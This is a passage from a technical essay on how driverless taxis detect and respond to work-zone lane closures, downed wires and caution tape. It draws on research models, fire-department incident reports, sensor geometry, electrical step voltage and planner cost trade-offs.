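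Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language model to label the closed side explicitly. From one image and the first stretch of the car's path, the model outputs the lane status (closed, shifted or open, or the whole road closed) and the "hazard side", where the work is. It then outputs a manoeuvre and a path of fifteen points. Because the model produces these outputs in order, the lane status and hazard side can influence the path.

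When the model named a side, it agreed with the human description of the scene 92.7% of the time. It named the opposite side in 5.2% of the 1,474 scenes whose description gave one. These figures imply that it was right in about two-thirds of the scenes and answered "none or both" in roughly 29%. Liu and colleagues consider this cautious, since a missing answer only switches off one of their checks, while a reversed answer would flag a good path. But for a taxi approaching a closed lane, a missing answer is almost the same as missing the closure unless the software slows the car in response.

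### Old paint and the stored map

On long projects, crews should remove or cover signs and markings that contradict the temporary route. On shorter jobs, FHWA allows the old markings to stay visible as long as other devices emphasise the right path. An overnight lane closure will therefore often keep its original lane markings, and vehicles have to follow the cones instead.

A coned-off lane is difficult for software that combines several sources of evidence. The map and the paint both indicate an open lane, and only the cones indicate a closure, so a simple majority would keep the lane open. But the mapping company recorded the lane from the paint, so the map adds little evidence beyond the paint itself. The software should give a coherent row of cones more weight than the map and paint together, but it should not do the same for a single cone on the verge.

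The evidence for leaving the lane also tends to be far ahead of the car. In about a quarter of the SAGE scenes, the human driver's path clearly differed from where the car would have gone by continuing its recent motion. In 90.9% of those scenes, the difference began only in the last third of the path. Software can therefore look accurate for most of the path and still end up on the wrong side of the cones.

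Liu and colleagues generated possible paths in two ways. One generator receives only the visible road surface, and the other also receives the positions of cones, barriers, signs and workers. In one example scene, the ten candidate paths closest to the human driver's all came from the second generator. Across all scenes, adding these positions cut the average error of the best available path only from 6.63 to 6.04 pixels, because the road surface alone was usually enough to generate a good path.

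### Signs, arrow boards and flaggers

Signs give the most explicit information but are hard to read at a distance. Ghosh and colleagues tested Glass, a program that finds and reads text in images, on ROADWork's signs. It read 56.0% of words correctly overall, but only 13.2% on signs smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels. Accuracy on the small signs rose to 34.5% when the researchers first located each sign with their own detector and enlarged the cropped image to twice its size. Even then, the program misread about two in three words on the signs that would give the earliest warning. Dirt and vandalism also caused errors on nearby signs.

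Software that reads the words correctly must still determine who each sign is for. Some signs in the dataset are for pedestrians or delivery drivers, and others make sense only together with a second sign. Portable electronic signs can split a message between two alternating screens, so a single image may capture only half of it.

An arrow board, a panel of yellow lamps that shows drivers which way to merge, is a better cue to which side is closed. FHWA permits the arrow only for lane closures on roads with several lanes in one direction, and forbids it where lanes only shift. An arrow to the right therefore means the lane on the left is closed. Boards for fast, busy roads must be legible from a mile away. A lane may still be closed when the board shows no arrow, because a board beside a closed lane on a two-lane, two-way road may show only a general caution pattern.

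Arrow boards flash, so software that looks at single images can miss the lit arrow. The lamps flash 25 to 40 times a minute and must be lit for at least half of each cycle, so at the slowest rate they can be dark for 1.2 seconds. SAGE uses a single image, which may be taken while the lamps are dark. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) criticises most existing systems for judging one frame at a time and for not distinguishing between approaching a construction zone, entering it, driving through it and leaving it. The software needs to remember what the car passed earlier to recognise that a car in an empty buffer space is still inside the zone.

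A car needs to watch flaggers the longest. In one ROADWork sequence, a worker holds up a STOP sign and then turns it to SLOW as a truck comes past in the other direction. SLOW gives permission to go, but the car should still wait for the truck. An object detector would report a worker and a sign in every frame, even though the correct action changes. Neither project covers this properly, because Ghosh and colleagues limited their work on fine detail to signs and arrow boards, and Liu and colleagues left flaggers out of their safety checks.

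### Vision-language models and the path they choose

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorkDrive* that vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text, detect the cones but base their reasoning on things that were more common in training, such as traffic lights and pedestrians. As a result, the cones have too little influence on the car's path.

To fix this, they created better explanations for the model to learn from. Separate perception programs first listed the objects in each ROADWork scene, with their positions and rough distances. A language model then used the list to explain the human driver's decision. The researchers withheld the later frames while it chose the causes, so that it could not work backwards from what the driver did next. They kept only explanations that a second model rated at least 8 out of 10.

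Training on these explanations reduced the average path error by 9.0% compared with training on paths alone. Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its path matched the manoeuvre it had stated, which reduced the error by another 3.0%. The gains are modest, but they support the idea that part of the problem is connecting the cones to a decision. Path error is the average distance in the image between the predicted path and the one the human drove. It is only an indirect measure of safety, because a path close to the human's can still clip the cones.

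The SAGE results show the same weakness more directly. Of the vision-language model's unmodified paths, 2.25% ended on the hazard side, even though the model usually named that side correctly. The full system therefore chooses the final path from 120 candidates that geometric software proposes and ranks, with the model's own path counting for 30% of the final ranking. A last check, based on the MUTCD, tests whether the chosen path enters the work space, crosses the line of devices or ends on the hazard side. If it does, the system looks for a similar path that passes.

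The table compares this system with two simpler methods. A path counts as a serious violation if it hits an object, runs through the work space for more than a fifth of its length, or crosses the line of devices. The critical scenes are the 137 in which continuing straight would cause a serious violation.

| Method | Average path error | Serious violations, 2,086 scenes | Serious violations, 137 critical scenes |
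|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight on | 21.51 pixels | 6.57% | 100%, by definition |
| Geometry alone | 12.85 pixels | 2.73% | 34.3% |
| Full SAGE system | 11.79 pixels | 1.73% | 24.1% |

The last column matters most for closures, because continuing straight on is harmless in about 93% of the scenes, which makes every method look good on average. Where the car had to respond to the cones, the full system still failed in about a quarter of scenes. It succeeded in roughly 14 more scenes out of 137 than geometry alone, which is real progress, though the sample is small.

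The checks also raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues excluded 220 of their 2,306 scenes from the violation counts because the human driver's own path failed at least one check. Human drivers pass close to cones, and a safe path can seem to touch them in a flat image. A taxi that refused every path that failed these checks would stop needlessly in nearly a tenth of such scenes.

The model's speed is another limit. On a workstation graphics card, the model took 0.71 seconds to output the hazard side and the manoeuvre, and about 3.1 seconds to finish its path. A car at 65 mph covers about 21 m and 90 m in those times. The geometric part runs without waiting for the model, so the car always has some path to follow. However, the accuracy figures assume that the model's answer is available when the system chooses.

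ROADWork is also limited as training data for preventing incursions. All its paths come from cars that got through, so a model trained on them learns how to pass a construction zone but gets no examples in which the right decision is not to enter. SAGE predicts the shape of a path but not the car's speed, and it cannot output a decision to stop.

These are all research models tested on recorded images. Deployed taxis have several cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, and their makers train on far larger private datasets, so these error rates do not apply to them. The studies are more useful for showing which steps are difficult. In a filing with NHTSA, Waymo cites a failure to recognise construction zones, which suggests that at least some of these steps are also difficult for deployed cars.

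### When the layout departs from the manual

**Missing and fallen cones.** If one cone is missing from the straight row, the gap doubles to 260 feet, and a car at 65 mph has 2.7 seconds to drift through it. A fallen cone is lower than a standing one, and its reflective bands may no longer face traffic. The software can bridge gaps by drawing a line from one cone to the next, but that line needs a maximum length. If the maximum is too short, the software will treat the gap left by a single missing cone as an opening. If it is too long, the software will close openings the crew left on purpose, such as at an exit.

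Barricades raise a similar difficulty. When a road is legally closed but residents still need access, crews usually leave part of its width open. A taxi may then use the gap if its passenger lives there, but not if it is passing through. Only the sign and the taxi's destination determine whether it may enter.

FHWA recommends closing lanes on busy roads at off-peak times and considering night work, but nearly all of ROADWork's images show daylight and good weather. Its published scores therefore reflect easier conditions than those at many freeway closures. At night, reflective bands make cones stand out in headlights, but floodlights, flashing beacons and oncoming headlights can wash out part of a camera image. Lidar should still detect most of the cones in a row, but the same glare can wash out the signs in the camera image.

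When a ramp is closed only by a sign, the car has no line of cones to detect or slant to measure. The painted lanes, the map and the free space all suggest that the ramp is open, so the car must read the sign and apply it to the right ramp at the right hour. FHWA advises crews to close roads with large striped barricades, which would give a car something solid to detect. Waymo's account of the Phoenix incursions mentions only ramp-closure signs, though barricades may also have been there. If signs were the only marking, better cone detection would not have kept those cars out.

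**A pit behind a low barrier.** Lidar can detect a hole because the pulses that should come back from the road surface are missing. A barrier in front of the hole can hide this. If the lidar is at height h and the barrier has height b and is a distance d away, the barrier hides the ground behind it for a length of

b·d/(h − b)

A barrier 0.5 m high and 25 m away hides the 8.3 m of road behind it from a roof-mounted lidar at a height of 2 m. If a 4 m long pit began right behind the barrier, the lidar would not detect it until the car was within 12 m of the barrier, and a car at 30 mph needs about 25 m to stop. The software therefore has to treat the barrier as a reason to stop, even when the road beyond it looks intact.

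## Downed wires and caution tape

After a storm, plastic caution tape may be the only thing between traffic and a fallen wire, and the wire may be too thin for a driverless car's sensors to detect in time. In March 2023, two driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco drove through caution tape and into a fallen wire.

### Clay Street, 21 March 2023

A windstorm that day brought down a record number of trees in the city, according to Mission Local (2023). A resident told SFGate, in an account that Boing Boing reprinted, that two large trees fell along Clay Street and the second hit the overhead wires of a bus line. Those wires power electric trolleybuses run by Muni, the city's transit agency.

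The fullest account comes from the crew of Engine 41, in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* file, a collection of reports on driverless cars from April 2022 to August 2023. Muni cut the power to the wires at the crew's request, but the wires still lay on the road in places and rose from there in an arc to the next pole. The crew closed the block between Hyde and Leavenworth streets with caution tape and folding sandwich boards.

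At 9:56 p.m. the crew responded to an "electrical hazard" at the top of that block. Two Cruise cars had driven up the hill through the tape at Hyde, hit the low wire and caught it on their roof equipment. They then drove through a second line of tape at Leavenworth. The wire tightened as the cars climbed, and they stopped in the intersection. Two Cruise employees took manual control, but they had to reverse the cars half a block before the wire was slack enough to remove. Photographs with the report showed tape and a sandwich board wrapped around a vehicle.

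Accounts differ on how many cars caught the wire. Slashdot's *Driverless Taxis are Causing More 'Disruptions', San Francisco Officials Complain* summarises a San Francisco Chronicle article that reported one, but the fire crew described the wire on the roofs of both cars. The crew was there, so its account is probably more accurate, although its report wrongly dates the storm to 2022. Nobody was in the cars and nobody was hurt.

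The crew criticised the cars for not recognising that tape and boards closed the road, and for not detecting the heavy wire, either before they hit it or while they dragged it. Cruise told ABC7 News that some of its cars had "briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines" and that some had driven on by themselves. It did not disclose how many, so other cars may have passed through storm damage without getting stuck. It also did not explain why the cars failed to stop for the tape. Stumpf (2023) wrote in *Cruise Autonomous Robotaxis Rear-Ends Bus, Get Tangled in Power Lines* that the cars either ignored the tape or could not detect it.

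The Clay Street incident is the only wire contact in the Fire Department's file and still the only well-documented case of a driverless taxi catching a fallen wire. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. The lack of later cases is weak evidence that the problem is gone, because fallen wires are rare and a car that rolls over a slack, dead wire may leave nothing to report.

### How much of the cordon the sensors could detect

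An object of width w at distance d covers an angle of about

θ = w/d

in radians. A 10 mm wire, roughly the thickness of a trolleybus wire, covers 0.010/25 = 0.0004 radians at 25 m, which is 0.4 milliradian or 0.023 degrees. The distance matters because a car at 30 mph needs about 25 m to stop. The table assumes a camera with 32 pixels per degree and a lidar whose scan lines are 0.1 degrees apart, or 44 mm at that distance.

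| Object at 25 m | Size | Angle | Camera pixels | Lidar lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | 10 mm | 0.023° | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Caution tape or a large fire hose | 76 mm | 0.17° | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Sandwich board | 1 m | 2.3° | 73 | 23 |

The wire is near the limit of what either sensor can detect. The tape is thin, but a camera can detect it, at least when it hangs flat and the headlights hit it. The boards are about as tall as a small child, and a car that could not detect an object of that size at 25 m would have a much more serious safety problem than failing to detect fallen wires.

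Cruise has not published what the sensors recorded that night. The boards may have stood to either side, and the cars may have pulled them along by the tape. Even so, the cars twice drove through a cordon with parts large enough to detect. This suggests a failure to interpret the cordon more than a lack of sensor resolution.

Other reports in the San Francisco Fire Department file support this reading. In June 2022, a driverless car stopped in front of pressurised fire hoses lying across a street, then accelerated to between 10 and 15 mph and drove over them. In April 2023, a Cruise car approached cones that firefighters had set out for a hose drill, stopped, and then drove into the work area and through the stream of water. Both cars had presumably detected something, since they stopped at the right place, but the detection did not keep them from driving on.

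Caution tape is hard for software to identify because it resembles things that a car should drive through. Leaves, plastic bags and steam from manholes also produce faint, moving sensor returns, and a taxi that braked hard for each of them would be a hazard. Unlike a drifting bag, tape is fixed at both ends and usually runs across the whole street at a fairly constant height. Software that looks only at small patches of the scene will miss this shape, just as it can detect single cones without recognizing that they form a row.

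### Detecting the wire itself

A wire thinner than a pixel still changes the pixel's brightness in proportion to the area it covers, so a dark wire that fills 0.7 of a pixel can be quite visible against a pale sky. If the wire falls across the boundary between two pixels, it changes each by about half as much. One slightly dark pixel looks like noise, but a wire produces a long line of them. Averaging along N pixels reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so software that averages along 400 pixels can detect a line 20 times fainter than it could from a single pixel.

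That calculation assumes the wire has some contrast with its background. At ten in the evening, a dark wire against a dark sky or an unlit building may have almost none. Rain on the lens and glare from emergency lights reduce it further.

After a camera detects a wire, the taxi must still work out whether the wire is 5.5 m above the road, where a trolleybus wire should be, or 1.5 m above it. Two side-by-side cameras normally measure distance by matching the same point in both images, but every point along a level wire looks alike, so the software can't tell which points match. The wire's ends, or a clamp or leaf caught on it, may provide a point that can be matched.

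The car's own motion helps more in judging a wire's height. If a roof camera is 1.9 m above the road and the car advances from 25 m to 20 m before the wire, a wire in its normal place, 3.6 m above the camera, rises by about 64 pixels in the image. A wire 1.5 m above the road, which is 0.4 m below the camera, moves down by about 7 pixels. The software can easily tell the two apart if it tracks the wire for those 5 m, which takes 0.37 seconds at 30 mph. A wire level with the camera will catch the sensors on the roof, but it hardly moves in the image.

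**Partial lidar returns.** Suppose first that each laser pulse is a perfectly thin ray. The scan lines are 44 mm apart at 25 m, so a level 10 mm wire has only about a 23% chance of lying on one of them. If it does, the lidar may return a point every few centimetres across the whole street; otherwise it returns nothing. A slanting wire returns some points more reliably, but fewer than a level wire that lies on a scan line. A wire that spans 2 m of height crosses about 46 scan lines, and about ten pulses should hit it if neighbouring pulses within a line are also 0.1 degrees apart.

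Real pulses spread as they travel, typically by an angle on the order of 2 milliradians, which makes the spot 50 mm wide at 25 m. A 10 mm wire through the middle of the spot intercepts about a quarter of the light, and the rest continues to the road or a building behind. The lidar then receives a weak echo followed by a strong one. A sensor that keeps only the strongest echo will report the surface behind and miss the wire. Keeping several echoes per pulse solves this, but it also keeps more of the weak first echoes from raindrops, exhaust and dust.

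Software can combine points from several scans to fill in a sparse object, but only if the object stays still. A wire that swings half a metre to each side every three seconds moves at about 1 m/s in the middle of its swing. At ten scans a second, it shifts about 10 cm between scans, which is more than twice the spacing between lidar lines at 25 m. Combining these scans produces a faint cloud of points instead of a line.

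The wire's shape is also unusual. On Clay Street the wire lay on the road at one point and hung from a pole at another. If a wire drops in a straight line from 5.5 m to the ground over 30 m, a car 2 m high can pass under it near the pole, but along the last 11 m the car will either catch the wire or drive over it. A real wire sags, which makes the low stretch longer. A single height measurement near the pole would therefore make the way look clear when it isn't.

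A metal wire can return a strong radar echo, but a long, smooth wire reflects somewhat like a mirror, sending most of the echo back only where the beam meets it at a right angle. A wire lying diagonally across a street can reflect the signal away from the car, so radar can't be relied on to detect wires that other sensors miss.

### Why software discards wires

A common lidar filter makes downed wires harder to detect. It removes clusters that have too few points, or whose points appear in only one or two scans, so that the car doesn't brake for rain and insects. A wire seen from 25 m produces the same kind of sparse, flickering cluster, so the filter is likely to remove it too.

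The second filter removes anything higher than the car. A driving system has to ignore bridges, traffic signals and branches above the road, as well as thousands of ordinary wires in a city with trolleybuses. It compares each object's height above the road with the car's height plus a margin, so it needs a good estimate of the road surface some distance ahead.

A hill can make that estimate wrong. Suppose a car is on a level intersection at the foot of a street with a 10% slope, and a wire 25 m up the hill hangs 1.8 m above the road, low enough to catch the car. The road there is 2.5 m higher than the intersection, so the wire is 4.3 m above the car's own level. Software that assumed the road stayed flat would classify the wire as safely overhead. Nobody has shown that this happened on Clay Street, though the cars were driving uphill and the slope later tightened the wire. A map with accurate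 elevations would avoid the error.

Neither filter explains why the cars kept going after contact. Collision-detection software usually relies on a sudden jolt, which a slack wire may not produce because the tension builds gradually as the car pulls. Cruise cars could register much lighter contact in other circumstances. In May 2023, a firefighter moved a sensor mounted where the wing mirror would be on a Cruise car named Carnation, and the car's screens displayed a message that it had reported a collision. This suggests that the Clay Street cars could detect contact in general but lacked a suitable test for a wire on the roof, though the comparison is loose because the cars may have run different software.

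One such test would compare the motor's power use with the car's acceleration. A car that needs steadily more power on a constant slope may be dragging something. The roof sensors can provide a second check, because a wire lying across a lidar unit should produce a very close return, or a blind stripe, that moves with the car.

### Research on thin and unknown obstacles

Pilots and drone operators have faced this problem for longer than taxi companies. Helicopter pilots learn to look for the poles, which are visible long before the wires and show where the wires must be. Some helicopters carry lidar designed to detect cables. Drone researchers commonly detect wires by labelling each pixel as wire or background. They often add computer-generated wires to the training images because labelled photographs of real ones are scarce.

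The aircraft methods only partly carry over to cars. An aircraft should avoid every wire, but a taxi in San Francisco passes under wires all day and must react only to the few that are out of place. The car therefore has to find the line and then measure its height. It can slow down or stop while it collects more evidence, which a helicopter in forward flight cannot easily do.

Researchers in automated driving have concentrated on the more general question of whether a system can detect a kind of object that was absent from its training data. Four public test sets have shaped this work. Lost and Found contains street scenes with small objects on the road, such as boxes and other lost cargo. Fishyscapes reuses some of those images and adds ordinary street scenes with unfamiliar objects pasted in. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for unusual objects anywhere in the picture and another for obstacles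 on the road ahead. CODA, the collection of rare objects mentioned earlier, labels each object with a box instead of marking its pixels.

None of the four was built around fallen wires or scores them separately, so a high result is little evidence of how a system would handle a scene like Clay Street. By 2023, the best methods had passed 90% average precision on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. CODA looked much harder at its release in 2022, when detectors trained on ordinary driving data reached an average recall of at most 12.8%. Average recall is the share of objects a detector finds, averaged over looser and stricter standards for how well the box must fit. The gap is partly due to the different tasks, since CODA requires a box around each object and the detectors tested on it had not been designed to find unknown things.

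The scoring methods also give thin objects little weight, because average precision on these tests counts pixels instead of objects. A wire one pixel thick and 1,000 pixels long covers 1,000 pixels, while a crate 60 pixels square covers 3,600. A method that finds the crate but misses the wire, the more dangerous of the two, has still found 78% of the obstacle pixels.

Another common measure is the false positive rate at 95% recall. The researchers set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of all obstacle pixels, then count what fraction of the ordinary pixels the method flags by mistake. Even a rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false pixels in a million pixels of ordinary road, as many as the whole wire occupies. The software then has to tell the wire from the false pixels by shape, since the wire's pixels form a line and the false ones may be scattered or clustered around shadows and cracks.

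SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores whole objects by comparing the area a method marks with the true area. The standard comparison divides the overlap by the combined area. If a method marks a two-pixel-thick wire one pixel too high, the overlap is one pixel out of a combined three, or 33%. The same mistake on a crate 60 pixels high gives 59 out of 61, or 97%. A car would respond correctly to either detection, but the wire scores as if the method had mostly missed it. A fairer test for wires would measure how far the marked line is from the true one and how much of the wire's length the method found.

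Restricting a test to the road surface creates another blind spot. In an image, an object lower than the camera appears in front of some piece of road further away. A camera at height h that faces a wire at height b and distance d places it over the road at a distance of

d·h/(h − b)

In the image from a camera 1.9 m above a flat road, a wire 1.5 m high and 25 m away appears as a faint line across road about 119 m away. A detection method is least reliable at that distance, and a developer might not look there for nearby hazards. A wire higher than the camera appears above the horizon, outside the road region. A test for fallen wires therefore has to include all the space the car's body will pass through, up to the top of its roof sensors. Testers could cover that space with mock wires at several heights.

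### Clues from poles, fire engines and dark signals

Drivers who avoid a fallen wire often notice other signs of damage before they see the wire itself. A leaning pole, a tree across a line, a broken bracket or a wire that ends in mid-air all suggest that something is down nearby. Cameras and lidar can detect these large objects from well beyond 25 m. A stored map also helps, because poles should not move. If a pole leans several degrees from its mapped position, or the lidar no longer detects it, the software can slow the car before it detects any wire.

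A fire engine is an even larger clue, but its position may be misleading. On the same evening as the Clay Street incident, Engine 25 was dealing with a fallen tree on Missouri Street. The crew had checked that no wires were down, put up tape and cleared a lane when a driverless Waymo car came down the hill at speed. It stopped a few feet from the engine, whose emergency lights were on. A second Waymo car then braked late, swerved around the first and stopped a few feet from the crew's officer. The officer doubted that the cars would have stopped in time if the firefighters had still been working on the tree in the dark.

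Stopping at a fire engine can also be too late. In August 2023, Engine 42 was fighting a car fire with a hose across the street. Other drivers stopped and turned around, but a Cruise car drove over the hose and stopped just short of the engine. The human drivers apparently treated the whole scene as closed, whereas the Cruise car reacted to the vehicle in its path. If the hose had been a live wire, the car would have driven over it before stopping. A useful rule would keep the car outside the whole area occupied by the engine, crew and equipment, with a margin for anything too thin to detect.

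Dark traffic signals are a much weaker clue that a wire is down. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The cars treated them as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the surge in requests caused delays. Nearly all of those signals must have been dark because of the substation fire rather than a wire at the intersection, so a car that refused to pass any dark signal would have been stranded for no benefit.

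A dark traffic signal is more informative when combined with other evidence. If it is dark after a windstorm and stands next to a leaning pole, the car should approach more slowly and lower its threshold for reporting a thin line across the road. Waymo has since updated its fleet to give cars more context about regional power outages, Smart Cities Dive reported. This could help a car distinguish a citywide blackout from a single dark block, where local damage is more likely. However, Waymo presented the update as a response to the blackout, not to fallen wires.

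Tape is the strongest of these clues because somebody put it there on purpose. A car can obey the tape without identifying whether it marks a wire, a gas leak or a crime scene. On Clay Street, the crew had already found the hazard, had the power cut and closed the block, so a car that obeyed the tape would not have needed to detect the wire. Wire detection matters most before anyone arrives, and an operator can reduce exposure during that time by suspending service in a severe storm.

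### Why a fallen wire is dangerous at a distance

The wire on Clay Street was dead because Muni had cut the power at the firefighters' request. The firefighters noted that the incident would have been "much more hazardous" if the wire had been live. Mission Local counted this among the city's lucky breaks, though it was partly the result of the crew's request.

A live wire may lie still without sparks or noise, and a dead one can become live again when a utility's equipment automatically tries to restore power. Safety agencies and utilities therefore tell people to assume every fallen wire is live. Many US utilities advise staying at least 35 feet (about 10 m) away.

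The distance is necessary because current from the wire spreads through the ground. In the simplest model, with uniform soil and one point of contact, the voltage at distance r is

V(r) = ρI/(2πr)

where I is the current flowing into the ground and ρ is the resistivity of the soil. A person standing nearby has one foot closer to the wire than the other. If the feet are a distance s apart along the line leading away from the wire, the voltage between them is

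ΔV = (ρI/2π)·(1/r − 1/(r + s))

This difference, the step voltage, drives current up one leg and down the other. The table uses ρ = 100 ohm-metres, a plausible value for damp soil, and a current of 100 amperes from a street power line.

| Distance of the nearer foot from the wire | Normal stride (0.8 m) | Short shuffle (0.2 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 707 V | 265 V |
| 3 m | 112 V | 33 V |
| 10 m | 12 V | 3 V |

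Real streets have asphalt, pipes and wet patches, so these are illustrations, not safe limits. They still show why the standard advice is to stay 10 m away, which greatly reduces the step voltage, and why someone who has to move away should shuffle with their feet close together. A trolleybus wire carries roughly 600 V, much less than most street power lines but still enough to kill a person who touches it.

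The usual advice for people inside a car touching a live wire is to stay there, call for help and warn others to keep back. The car's metal body is at nearly the same voltage all round, so little current flows through someone sitting inside. Dry tyres offer some insulation, but it is unreliable, especially on a wet road. The greatest danger comes when a person steps out and touches the car and the ground at once, because the full voltage between them can then drive current through the person.

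Fire is the main exception to the advice to stay in the car. If the car is burning, the occupants should jump clear without touching the car and the ground at the same time, land with both feet together and shuffle away. Many people would find this difficult, and a passenger with a wheelchair or a small child may be unable to do it.

### When stopping is the wrong fallback

A driverless taxi that gets into difficulty is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. Whether this reduces the risk near a downed wire depends on where the car stops. If it stops before the caution tape, the passengers can get out safely or the car can take another route. If it stops between the tape and the wire, it may be too close to the wire for passengers to get out safely. If the car is touching a live wire, they cannot safely get out without help from the utility.

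Unlocking the doors then adds to the danger, because passengers will reasonably take it as a sign to get out. They already tend to do so when a driverless car stops unexpectedly. On 5 June 2023, a passenger left a Waymo car that was blocking a fire station and walked away. Ten days later, three people got out of another Waymo car when it blocked a rescue vehicle, and in July two people left a Cruise car. Getting out was harmless on an open street, but it could be fatal beside a live wire.

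Rescuers would be at risk too, because sensible ways to deal with a stalled taxi can involve touching it. The Fire Department's reports describe firefighters who pounded on a car's windows, leaned inside to speak to remote staff or opened the door to stop the car from moving. A car that has caught a wire therefore needs to warn people outside as well as its passengers. Its external speakers could tell those outside to keep back, while remote staff give the fire service and the utility the exact location.

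The better fallback is for the car to keep its doors closed, immediately tell the passengers clearly and aloud that there may be a live wire, and explain why they should stay inside. The car should not lock them in, since they must be able to escape a fire, but it should repeat the warning if someone reaches for a door handle. Remote staff should also speak to the passengers right away, because a frightened passenger is more likely to trust a person than a recording.

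A false alarm does fairly little harm. If the object on the roof is only a branch, the passengers lose a few minutes while staff check the cameras. The warning should still depend on some evidence of a wire, such as a line across the windscreen, a strange return from the roof lidar or a broken pole nearby. Telling passengers to stay inside after every unexplained stop would be bad advice when the car had stopped in a lane of moving freeway traffic or begun to fill with smoke.

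Whether the car should try to drive clear is harder to decide. Some guidance for heavy machinery operators recommends breaking contact with a line if the machine can do so safely, which may be reasonable when a wire has only brushed the car's bodywork. If the wire is tangled in the roof sensors, though, moving the car can pull down a pole, drag a live end towards bystanders or stretch the wire until it snaps. The Cruise employees on Clay Street could reverse half a block because the power was already off. With a live wire, the car should stay where it is, even if it blocks the street, until the utility confirms that the line is dead.

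## How the planner weighs a closure against other hazards

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA recall 26E026. The mistake was in how the software responded to the hazard after detecting it, so better sensors would have done little to help.

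A planner can mistakenly send a car into a closure even when the car has detected the cones. The detection may add a penalty to paths that cross the cones, but other paths have penalties too, for braking hard, cutting in front of a lorry or losing time. If every other path has a higher total penalty, the car drives between the cones.

### Planning by cost

*Mosaic* (2026) describes a research planner that first discards unsafe paths and then scores the rest on time to collision, progress and comfort. Time to collision has the largest weight, and comfort mostly breaks ties. The planner also checks how much of each path lies inside the drivable area and whether the car would be driving against traffic. A path through an empty coned-off lane would do well on all of these measures if the software still counted the lane as drivable, because there would be nothing to hit and no traffic to slow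 the car.

A planned route can also lead a car into a closure. The planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises sideways deviation from a reference path and applies a softer collision penalty when the probability of a collision is below 5%. If the reference path still runs down the closed lane, the planner penalises the car for leaving that lane but not for staying in it.

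*Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) assigns an infinite penalty to any path that overlaps another vehicle. The penalty for approaching the road edge rises steeply, but the planner can still choose a path near the edge if the alternatives are worse.

A developer has to decide whether the planner gives entering a closure an infinite or a finite penalty. With an infinite penalty, the car would stay out of a closed lane even if an officer waved it in or a lorry swerved towards it. With a finite penalty, a large enough danger elsewhere outweighs the closure. That is sensible in an emergency, but it also means that the car will sometimes enter a closure it has recognised.

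The size of a finite penalty can depend on constants that are easy to overlook. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) turns each violation of a driving rule into a cost of roughly

(z/σ)²

where z is the size of the violation and σ is a scale that the researchers choose for that rule. For collisions σ is 0.5 m, so a violation of 1 m costs 4. Suppose a developer added a rule about closures and set σ to 5 m. A car 1 m past the cones would then incur a cost of only 0.04. The researchers rescale the costs before combining them, so that no rule dominates just because its numbers run larger, but someone still has to choose how much each rule should count.

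### Trade-offs learned from driving data

Waymo's planner learns most of its trade-offs instead of taking them from a list of weights. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that generates paths and trains in simulation, with rewards or penalties for its actions. A second model, the Critic, grades the driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic checks for breaches of safety and traffic law, jerky turns, and uncomfortable braking. After training, the trade-off between entering a closure and braking hard is spread across the network's parameters, so engineers cannot look up the penalty for entering a closed lane. They can only estimate it from what the car does in many scenes.

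Rare situations have little influence on such a planner unless the developer gives them extra weight. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) searched about 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual and difficult scenes. An automated filter kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%. Construction was one of eleven categories of these scenes. If a planner trained on the raw logs and incurred a penalty of 100 in every one of them, its average penalty would rise by only 0.03, which slightly smoother ordinary driving could offset.

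A good network can avoid this trade-off when rare scenes look different from ordinary ones, because it can learn a separate response for each. The trade-off is hardest to avoid when they look alike, as a closed lane and an open one do from far away. Waymo's Critic also flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, and the company generates better alternatives to train on, so training does not depend only on how often each scene occurs.

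The score that developers use to compare planners also matters. Xu and colleagues criticise a widely used one, PDMS, for emphasising progress and comfort heavily. PDMS also penalises leaving the road, even where a car might reasonably do so in an emergency. Xu and colleagues instead had experts rate three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10, then measured how close a planner came to the paths the experts preferred. However, each path lasts only five seconds, or about 145 m at 65 mph. A freeway taper can be 238 m long, so the rated path may end before the lane does.

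A model that reasons in words could also describe a closure correctly and still output a path into it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), a German dataset paper, scores whether a model's path agrees with the reasoning it gives. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside clear lanes, where its vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. The company does not disclose how heavily the planner weighs that signal against its other inputs.

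Waymo also has a separate validation layer, which it calls a "hard backstop", that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer can enforce a closure only if it receives data showing that the lane is closed. Waymo says the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, so if that model missed the cones, the validation layer might well miss them too.

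### How sure the car has to be

A short calculation shows how much the outcome depends on these trade-offs. Let p be the probability that the lane ahead is closed, C_enter the cost of driving into a closed lane and C_avoid the cost of avoiding a lane that turns out to be open. If the car carries on, its expected cost is p·C_enter. If it brakes or merges, its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_avoid, because the manoeuvre was unnecessary only if the lane was open. The car should therefore avoid the lane when

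p·C_enter > (1 − p)·C_avoid

Adding p·C_avoid to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

p > C_avoid/(C_avoid + C_enter)

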